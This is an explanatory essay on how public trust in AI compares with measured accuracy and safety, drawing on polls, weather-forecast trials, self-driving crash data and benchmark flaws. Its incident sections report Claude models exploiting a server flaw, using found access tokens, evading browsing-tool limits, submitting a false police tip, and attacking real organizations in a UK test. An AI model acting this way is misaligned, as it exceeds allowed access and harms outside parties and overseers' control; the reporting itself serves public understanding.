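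A system that is usually right may still not be worth relying on. GPT-4o's confident answers are wrong 14% of the time, so skipping the check makes sense only if a mistake would be less than about seven times as bad as the trouble of looking the answer up. If one answer in three is wrong, the limit falls to three times. Missing a voter registration deadline is far more than seven times as bad as spending two minutes on an election office's website, so people who don't rely on chatbots for this kind of question are behaving sensibly, even if they underestimate how often the answers are right.

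In a May 2026 poll of 1,501 US adults, more than a quarter said that in the past week they had acted on an AI answer without checking it (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). About as many said they had used AI for medical information that week. The poll did not record what the unchecked answers were about, and many may have been on low-stakes topics such as recipes or films.

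In the AP-NORC poll, 35% of people said it was easy to use AI to get reliable information in daily life, but only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 42% said it was difficult. People who find verification difficult will have trouble learning how often AI answers are wrong.

People can doubt AI in polls and overrate it in experiments partly because the two settings prompt different judgments. A poll question brings to mind a whole technology, its makers and its effects on society. A person reading a chatbot's answer sees a fluent paragraph about their own problem, often with reasons attached, and nothing that suggests an error. Someone who tells a pollster they have little confidence in AI may still accept what it tells them about a rash. The people who doubt AI and the people who overrate it are also partly different groups, since people who never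 use AI hold many of the strongest doubts.

Researchers could measure the gap directly by asking people who use a particular chatbot how many of 100 questions of a stated kind it would answer correctly, then having experts grade its answers to such questions in the same month. None of these national polls did this, though Steyvers and colleagues did something similar in the laboratory with exam questions.

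### Self-driving cars

Crashes are easier to score than news answers and leave less room for argument about what counts as an error. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

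| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% lower |
| Injury crashes with motorcycles | 82% lower |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death | 85% lower |

The public was much less positive. In an American Automobile Association (AAA) survey published in February 2025, 61% of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. A year earlier, the figures were 66% and 9%.

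The crash study has several weaknesses. Its researchers work for Waymo, although they used crash reports that federal regulators require and published their method. The figures for human drivers come mostly from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers raised the human crash rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, a 92% reduction would still be about 88%.

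The last row of the table is the least certain because serious crashes are rare. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths alone. At the average US rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over the same distance.

Waymo's cars also drove in a few cities with mostly mild weather, on streets the company had mapped in detail. The human drivers in the comparison included drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo has therefore shown that its taxis crash less than the mix of drivers on the same roads, which is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow them. Many people think of themselves as careful, sober drivers, and a driver like that in a new car would be harder to beat.

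The AAA survey has the opposite problem, because it covers self-driving vehicles in general. Waymo's record is not evidence about cars from a company that has just started testing. Some drivers may also have been thinking of driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a person to watch the road.

People can be afraid of something without overestimating its risk. Many people who know that flying is safer than driving are afraid of flying, and a passenger can believe that a driverless car is safer than a taxi with a driver and still dislike riding without one. So the two sets of figures don't prove that people overestimate how often self-driving cars crash, although it would be surprising if most people put the rate as low as the study did.

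Personal experience is almost no help in judging the safety of self-driving taxis. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and a self-driving taxi has 80% fewer. Someone who rides 50 miles a week would expect to be in an injury crash about once in 96 years with human drivers and once in 480 years with the taxi, so no rider will live long enough to notice the difference. An American who follows the weather sees more than a hundred forecasts a month and can check most of them, while a passenger has to rely on published statistics, news of crashes or how smoothly the car brakes.

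A smooth ride may well change riders' minds, although it is poor evidence about rare crashes. Trust grew by four points between the two AAA surveys, while Waymo was expanding. As with chatbots, people who have tried the service are probably more positive than those who haven't, but some of them tried it because they were already positive.

### How good the yardstick is

A gap between public opinion and measured accuracy is evidence of public error only if the measurement is sound, and measurements of AI accuracy are often flawed.

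SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and automated tests check the change. For a time, AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, said that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

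Training on benchmark problems raises a model's score, while faulty tests that reject correct solutions lower it. Suppose two models would each solve 60% of new problems. The first saw a fifth of the benchmark's problems in training and solves all of those, so it solves 68% of the total (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). The second saw half of them and solves 80%. If faulty tests then reject 15% of correct solutions, the published scores are 58% and 68%. The first score happens to be close to the true 60%, and the second model leads by ten points only because it saw more of the problems in training. A programmer who has used both and thinks them equally good would be right, despite the benchmark scores.

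Even a flawless benchmark may consist of tasks unlike the ones a person brings. The accuracy that a given user gets is an average weighted by what that user asks:

user's accuracy = s₁ × a₁ + s₂ × a₂ + …

Each s is the share of the user's questions that are of one kind, and each a is the system's accuracy on that kind. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of general-knowledge questions and 70% of questions about local rules. A pupil who asks nine general questions for every local one will get right answers 92.5% of the time. A landlord who asks four local questions for every general one will get them 75% of the time. If the benchmark contains only general questions, the landlord will seem to underrate the chatbot by 20 points, even though 75% is correct for the landlord's questions.

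Some public doubt probably reflects real failures of this kind. In Potts and Sudhof's sample of conversations, the AI failed the least skilled users about a quarter of the time, even though they tended to bring it easier tasks than skilled users did. A voter who asked Claude about polling places in October and later found that the answer was out of date had seen a failure that no exam-based benchmark would have shown.

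Measured accuracy and public opinion may also refer to different systems. Companies report scores for their newest and strongest model, while many people use a free version, or tried a chatbot once in 2023 and gave up. Their opinion could be a fair summary of what they saw but out of date, just as someone who weights every past year equally will underrate a source that keeps improving.

The forecasts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* fit this explanation. They come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI experts and members of the public to predict specific developments in AI. On capability questions, the public agreed with the experts in only 9% of cases, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. People who expect slow progress have less reason to test a new model on a task that an old one failed.

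## Incident reports, safety tests and judgments of AI safety

Judging whether an AI system is safe is harder than judging whether its answers are right. Weather services issue forecasts every day, and anyone can check them against the weather that follows. Serious harm from AI is much rarer, so there are few cases to score, and its cause can be hard to trace. When customer data leaks, a company may need months to work out whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites or running code) caused the leak, and it may prefer not to tell anyone.

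Tornado warnings are the closest parallel in weather forecasting because they are infrequent and people barely notice how many are false alarms. But the National Weather Service checks every warning against what happened, while no agency checks the outcome of every task that people give to AI agents.

Judging safety also means considering the worst cases, which an average doesn't describe. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 uses, with trivial consequences, and another fails once in 10,000 uses but does 100 times as much harm each time. The second system fails less often but does ten times as much harm overall. Anthropic described a similar combination in its risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned release to date, meaning roughly that its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. But the model sometimes took concerning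 actions to get around obstacles, and its greater ability made it better at getting around restrictions.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system goes through 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1,000. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

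Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate the upper limit on a failure rate when no failures have been observed. After n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests it is about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

The upper limit is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the tests, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero. The table shows how often systems with different failure rates would get through 1,000 tests without a failure.

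| True failure rate | Chance of a clean record in 1,000 tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |

A clean test record gives almost no evidence of whether a system fails once in a million uses or once in 10,000. Testers would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million.

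The limit is also too low if the tests are not independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and run many variations of each. If the 1,000 tests are 50 variations of each of 20 scenarios, and the system behaves the same way in every variation of a scenario, the testers have in effect run 20 tests, and the upper limit is 14%. The limit also rises if the testers overlook some failures. If they catch only half, finding no failures in 1,000 tests is compatible with a failure rate of about 6 in 1,000.

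Test cases may not resemble real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the system fails on one in 20 of those and on none of the others, it will fail about 500 times in a million uses but pass every test. Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because testers often switch off safeguards and deliberately try to make the system fail.

### Claude's actions on real websites

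In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed actions Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and the company's own work. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token (a kind of digital key), and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a browsing tool.

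Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) has the fullest account of the incident, which involved a sensitive form belonging to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

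On 18 July, Claude reached a page about an unsolved homicide that included a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip went into the site's spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police, who say they heard about it on 7 October, called the delay "unacceptable". A person who sends the police an invented tip would probably never be found, and this one came to light only because Anthropic, which had caused it, checked its own records and told them.

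Other cases involved more technical skill. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it used a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. In another case, the same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

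Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. It thinks Claude wrote the false tip as example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. It also judges the real-world impact of all the cases to be minimal. These are the company's assessments of its own product. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

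Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that, when tested, blocked every case it had described. The company already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, so the result doesn't show what share of new kinds of misbehaviour the tools would stop.

### Incidents without denominators

To turn a list of incidents into a failure rate, people need to know the number of comparable runs. Anthropic presented the October cases as examples, and journalists concentrated on what had happened and how people reacted. Landymore's (2026) headline, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, focused on the anger of the police. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) led with the government sites. The Associated Press story, published by Fortune as *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a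 false tip* (2026), quoted the police on "real victims, grieving families" and called the case the latest example of AI models acting in unintended ways.

Neither the Associated Press story nor Bot Mutiny's longer account includes the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether Claude sent one false tip in a thousand runs of the webpage task or one in ten million.

Even when the number of runs is known, it is not obvious which ones to count, because most random webpages have no police form on them. If Claude came across five sensitive forms in a million runs and submitted one, its failure rate would be one in a million per run and one in five per opportunity. The per-run rate helps predict how many false tips the police will receive from such tests, while the per-opportunity rate is a better measure of how Claude behaves when it can do harm.

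Other incident reports include denominators, and they show how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected.

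Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later learned that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

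| Search or test | Incidents or runs with unsanctioned actions | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 3 incidents | about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| UK AI Security Institute test | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

The rate in the second row is about 2,500 times lower than in the first, although Claude's behaviour was the same. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations where such an incident was very unlikely, so including them mainly lowered the rate. The last row best shows what Mythos 5 does when someone asks it to hack and it can reach the internet, but it covers only 43 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The numerators aren't quite comparable either, because one of Anthropic's four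 incidents spanned four separate runs.

Denominators do reach the public when companies publish them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) mentioned the 141,000 runs in the first search, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* put the larger number in its headline. But companies have an interest in publishing the largest denominator they can defend, and a reader who divides four by 481 million will be far too reassured about hacking tests.

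When people don't know the total number of runs, they judge reliability by how easily examples come to mind. News coverage distorts these judgments much more than forgetting could. In the recall model, people would perceive a failure rate of one in a million as 1% only if failures were about 10,000 times as memorable as successes, but experiments on memory suggest ratios between 0.4 and 1.6. Newspapers, however, don't report the runs in which Claude read a webpage and did nothing strange, so readers never hear about those successes and can't recall them.

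The number of incidents in the news also depends on how hard companies look for them and how much they disclose:

reported incidents = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose two companies each carry out 100 million runs. The first has one failure per million runs, notices 80% of its failures and discloses all of them, so the public hears about 80. The second has five failures per million, notices 20% and discloses 20% of those, so the public hears about 20. Someone who judges by the number of disclosed failures would think the second company is four times as safe, even though it fails five times as often.

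Google's Gemini model guessed the login details for websites belonging to three real companies during a security test in May 2026. According to a report summarized by Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Weather services cannot withhold their errors in this way, because the public can see when a forecast was wrong.

### When one incident is strong evidence

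People are sometimes right to change their minds after a single incident. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that accidents differ in how much they signal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may change few people's views because people already understand how trains fail. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a country if people take it as a sign that engineers don't understand the technology.

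When a system has a short record, a single accident can be strong evidence about its safety, which supports Slovic's distinction. Suppose a company's self-driving cars have covered three million miles when one of them kills a pedestrian. If the cars were as safe as human drivers (1.3 deaths per 100 million miles), the chance of at least one death would be about 4%. If they were ten times as dangerous, it would be about 32%. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 89% sure that the cars are ten times as dangerous.

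After 300 million miles, the same death would be no surprise, since drivers as safe as humans would have caused about four.

An incident can also show that a kind of failure is possible. A single run of the UK test would have been enough to show that a model asked to attack a simulated network may not leave real organizations alone. This happened in nine of 43 runs, so it wasn't a fluke. Anthropic also edited one of its own transcripts to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the target was real. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour.

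Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This seems reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, but it is less reassuring for a business that gives an agent passwords and a difficult task. In the October cases, Claude got around restrictions while doing ordinary work such as a statistics project.

### Polls on the pace and control of AI

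AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most of the rest thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

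AP-NORC's interviews ended 11 days before Anthropic's October report, so the false tip can't have influenced the answers. Anthropic and the UK institute had published reports of other incidents between July and early September, but AP-NORC did not ask whether people had heard of them.

"Too fast" is also a poor measure of how dangerous people think AI is. About as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, so some who said "too fast" may have been thinking of their jobs. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% to 54%). As with the polls on AI accuracy, politics probably accounts for part of that gap.

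Surveys about self-driving cars come closer to measuring how an incident affects opinion. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In AAA surveys, the share of US drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and was still 71% in early 2019. The surveys had no comparison group that missed the news, and a driver also died that March in a Tesla using its driver-assistance system, so the rise can't be attributed to the Uber crash alone.

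Whether those drivers overreacted depends on which cars they were thinking of, because the AAA question covered every company's cars. By the calculation above, a death was strong evidence against Uber's cars, which had covered only a few million miles. It was much weaker evidence against other companies' cars, which had different software and sensors.

A randomized experiment could separate the two. Researchers could show one group the story of the false tip, a second group the same story with the number of runs, and a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone how many false tips to expect in a million such runs, and ask again a week later. The follow-up matters because people might use the number of runs to correct their first impressions, then forget it but still remember the story.

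People who say they are cautious about AI are not necessarily overestimating its failure rate. Suppose a firm is considering an AI agent that would make payments, saving $5 each time it works and costing $10,000 each time it fails. The firm loses money if the failure rate is above about one in 2,000. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is still about six times as high, so it would be sensible to wait until the agent had passed about 6,000. A manager could therefore refuse the agent now while believing that it will probably never fail.

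That defence of caution is strongest for uses where a failure would do serious harm and nobody has measured how often failures happen. It is weaker for judgments about AI in general. The false tip did little damage, and someone who stops using AI to summarize articles because of it has given a vivid incident too much weight.

### Confidence from uneventful use

People can become too fearful of AI after vivid incidents and too confident when they see none. Suppose an agent fails seriously once in 10,000 uses, and a million people each use it ten times a day. They will have about 365,000 serious failures in a year. Yet any one person has a 69% chance of seeing none, so most users will truthfully tell their friends that it has never gone wrong.

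Experiments with simple gambles show that people draw this conclusion. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev had students choose between losing 3 units for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Others learned about the options by sampling them, typically about 15 times in all, and 72% of them took it. Many had never drawn the large loss, and those who had usually drew it less than 10% of the time.

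Experts can make the same mistake when much more is at stake. NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Twenty-four successes give an upper limit of about 12% on the chance of loss, so the record did not favor either figure. In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

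Each safe flight had made the managers' figure seem more credible. The same could happen with AI agents, and faster, because a supervisor can see thousands of uneventful runs in a few weeks. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. If the supervisor then stops checking the agent's work, the record will look clean even when the agent fails.

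## Trials of ways to report uncertainty and evaluation results

People misjudge a source partly because they rely on the few cases they see or remember. A published record could correct these judgments, but only in a form people can use. Psychologists have tested ways to report reliability mostly with weather forecasts. They give some people a plain forecast and others the same forecast with its uncertainty stated, then compare the two groups' decisions and how much they trust the forecasts.

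### The road-salting experiments

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's low temperature and chose whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or do nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze. They received a real dollar for every $1,000 of their final virtual budget above $24,000. Salting minimizes expected cost when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiments in detail.

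In the main experiment, LeClerc analysed the decisions of 284 students, who saw one of four kinds of forecast. One group saw only the temperature. Two others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth saw the temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt, which was always the better choice given the chance of freezing. The forecasts were off by 3.3 degrees Fahrenheit on average on half the days, and by 6.5 degrees on the other half.

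The table covers the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts. The cost columns show how much more their decisions would be expected to cost per day than the best possible ones.

| Forecast | Extra cost, small errors | Extra cost, large errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
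| Temperature and number of days in 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing, in either form, made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only the temperature. They also coped better when the forecast errors doubled, which raised the extra cost by $382 a day for students who saw only the temperature and by $264 for those who also saw the chance as a percentage.

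Burgeno and Joslyn later wrote that showing people probabilities had reduced the effect of forecast error on both trust and decisions. LeClerc's analysis supports this only for decisions. Larger errors lowered trust in all four groups, and seeing a probability did not significantly reduce the drop.

The benefit also depended on seeing the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the kind of forecast made no significant difference to decisions or trust. After the forecasts improved, these students rated their trust in the accurate ones at 2.36, compared with 2.86 among students who had seen those forecasts first. Stating a probability may help a source keep trust, but it did not restore trust in this experiment.

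A low probability can also lead people to take too much risk. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, salting the roads was the better choice, but students who saw the percentage left them unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. Presumably "20%" sounded small. Only two of the 155 students who saw a probability described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. An AI developer that publishes a low failure rate could likewise lead users to take too much risk when a failure would have serious consequences.

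Advice alone did little to improve decisions or trust, even when LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind it to one group of students and its long-run benefits to another. In a third experiment, students who saw both advice and a probability made better decisions than students who saw only the temperature, and were no longer noticeably bolder when the chance of freezing was just above 17%. Trust rose significantly only for those who saw the chance as a number of days, so the experiment did not replicate the trust gain from percentages.

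### Other weather trials

Later experiments found smaller benefits. In Burgeno and Joslyn's experiment with real snow forecasts, students who also saw the probability of heavy snow rated their trust at an average of 3.99 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.82 for students who did not. Each inch of forecast error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 13% for students who saw the probability and by 17% for those who did not. Seeing the probability improved decisions by about 0.06 points per school, in a task where students lost 2 points for each school they closed.

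The probabilities also have to be well calibrated. In one of Burgeno and Joslyn's earlier experiments, heavy snow fell half the time whatever probability the forecast gave, and adding the probabilities made no difference. They also cite a 2015 experiment in which stating probabilities preserved trust better than reducing false alarms did. If that holds outside the laboratory, forecasters worried about false alarms could preserve more trust by giving probabilities than by issuing fewer warnings.

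Ripberger and colleagues' systematic review of this research, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that average people can make sense of probabilities if they are presented well, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions. The review covers 327 studies, according to *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023) by Ken Mylne, a science fellow at the Met Office. Mylne has since published peer-reviewed papers on the subject in the journal *Weather*. According to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, the papers' message is that public understanding should not stop forecasters from giving probabilities.

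Mylne describes two sets of experiments in which Britons made better choices with more information. At the University of Exeter, people who saw only a single temperature picked the most probable outcome 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for people who also saw the uncertainty. In an online game, more than 8,000 players ran an ice cream business using forecasts of rain and temperature. They did better when they saw a specific number, such as 40%, than when they saw the same chance as a symbol or as "high", "medium" or "low".

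The overall conclusion of the review by Ripberger and colleagues is slightly more favourable than the individual results. They write that nearly all the relevant studies found better decisions, more trust "and/or" more understanding, so a study can count as favourable if it found only one of these. Nearly all the trials described here were also games with fixed payoffs, and many of the players were students. The Met Office has its own reason to welcome the conclusion, because it was preparing to base its forecasts entirely on ensembles. But the improvement in decisions has been found in different countries and with different tasks, and it is better established than the improvement in trust.

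### When certainty earns more trust

Mylne reports several studies in which people judged forecasts with higher probabilities to be more accurate. They would probably think a 70% chance of sun is more accurate than a 30% chance of rain, although the two forecasts are the same. Studies of forecasts given as ranges have conflicting results. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* cites some in which people preferred a single figure or found wide intervals less trustworthy, and another that found the opposite.

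A forecaster could therefore seem more accurate by exaggerating, at least for a while. In the snow and road-salting experiments, students learned the outcome after each forecast, so they would have noticed false certainty quickly. People who read a chatbot's answer seldom learn whether it was right, which may be why the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments followed confident wording so closely.

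Uncertainty about an AI system's accuracy concerns something that already exists but has been measured imperfectly, whereas uncertainty about rain tomorrow concerns something that nobody can yet know. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, found no systematic investigation of how stating uncertainty about existing facts affects behaviour. There is much more research on uncertainty about the future, and the results on existing facts are scattered. In one study, students who imagined not knowing whether they had passed an exam were less likely to book a holiday than those who imagined knowing, and some would pay to postpone the decision. A company that publishes a wide range for its system's accuracy might likewise lead some customers to wait.

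### Telling people how accurate an AI is

Experiments on stated AI accuracy give less consistent results than the weather trials. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether texts were deceptive with help from a model that was much better at the task than they were. Telling them that the model was about 87% accurate produced about as much trust as showing them a heatmap, which colours the words that influenced the model. Even a random heatmap raised trust significantly. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also concerned deceptive texts, stating the model's accuracy alongside written guidelines did not significantly raise trust.

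*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made a system's accuracy easier to understand, but that people who understood it better did not necessarily rely on the system more sensibly.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust in it, and that the effect of stated accuracy could depend on what they observed. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also studied the effect of showing the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence changed people's beliefs about the model's accuracy, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed the model, especially once they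 had seen it perform.

How much weight people should give a few observed errors over a published accuracy figure depends on how unlikely those errors would be if the figure were right. Suppose a company reports that its system got 180 of 200 answers right, and a new user then sees it get six out of ten right. If the user's questions are like the company's, the combined record is 186 out of 210, or 89%, and the user should hardly change their estimate of its accuracy. But a system that is right 90% of the time would get four or more of ten answers wrong only about once in 78 tries, so the user has good reason to suspect that the company tested easier questions.

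Telling people when a system's confidence in an answer is low doesn't always stop them from following its mistakes. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of large crowds and to identify similar-looking animals with a model's help. Participants accepted wrong recommendations on tasks that they usually got right, even when they were told that the model's confidence was low.

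The most detailed recent trial, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), compared several ways of introducing an AI system to laypeople. In it, 418 UK adults viewed 15 photographs of skin lesions, each shown with a model's melanoma risk score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a heatmap. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its quality, earning a bonus for good estimates. Ventura and colleagues then compared the ratings with the model's actual performance.

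Before the task, some participants saw no examples. Others saw predictions the model was confident in, predictions it was unconfident in, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and was also told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's prediction. Only this disclosure reliably affected how well people's trust ratings for single cases matched the model's performance. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole.

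Participants' judgments depended much more on which 15 cases they saw than on what they had learned beforehand, and did not improve as they went along. They apparently never learned the correct diagnoses, which would explain the lack of improvement, since Jones and colleagues' students also failed to notice a bad assistant without feedback. The researchers had also picked some cases because they were unusual, including at least one confident mistake in each set, so the cases may have varied more than a patient's would.

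It is also still hard to work out how uncertain language models are. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several promising methods but say that computing uncertainty reliably is harder for these models than for earlier prediction systems. Until developers can do so, showing a confidence score beside each answer risks giving users meaningless numbers, as in the snow experiment in which the stated probabilities meant nothing.

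### What "unlikely" means

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and people disagree about what some of those words mean. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of how people translate such words into numbers and found broad agreement on most of them. The main exception was "possible", which some people took to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 language models 11 expressions of probability, such as "possible" and "unlikely", and asked them to rate each from 0 to 100. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to give higher numbers. For "possible", the models averaged about 51 and people about 37. Most models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" as more probable than people do. A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may therefore picture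 a smaller risk than the model associates with the word.

"Likely" and "unlikely" seem to be opposites, but people's numbers for them add up to 85, while the models' numbers add up to about 96. Petridis and colleagues found only weak evidence that the models' upward shift is larger for negative words than for positive ones. They also tested words in isolation, and context changes how people interpret them. According to Mylne's summary of the research, someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5% will probably take the same phrase to mean 10 to 15% for a hurricane.

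The usual remedy is to put a number next to the probability word, as in "unlikely (about a 15% chance)". Ripberger and colleagues cite seven studies supporting this and call the evidence strong. The number helps only if it is right, so an AI developer would have to check that first.

### An invented evaluation

Suppose a city housing office tests two versions of an AI assistant on the same 100 questions from tenants. The old version answers 80 correctly, and the new version answers 90. The office could report that accuracy rose from 80% to 90% or that errors halved. Both describe the same result, but the second sounds like a bigger change.

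Wording of this kind can change decisions. LeClerc describes an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same outcome was described as 400 deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

Each announcement also omits the actual error rates. Errors would also have halved if they had fallen from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, and accuracy would have risen ten points if it had gone from 40% to 50%. Giving the counts avoids this problem. The old version got 20 of the 100 questions wrong, and the new one got 10 wrong.

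The result is also less precise than it looks, because another 100 questions would have given a somewhat different score. A common formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) is:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For 90 right out of 100, the interval is about 83 to 94%. For 80 out of 100, it is about 71 to 87%.

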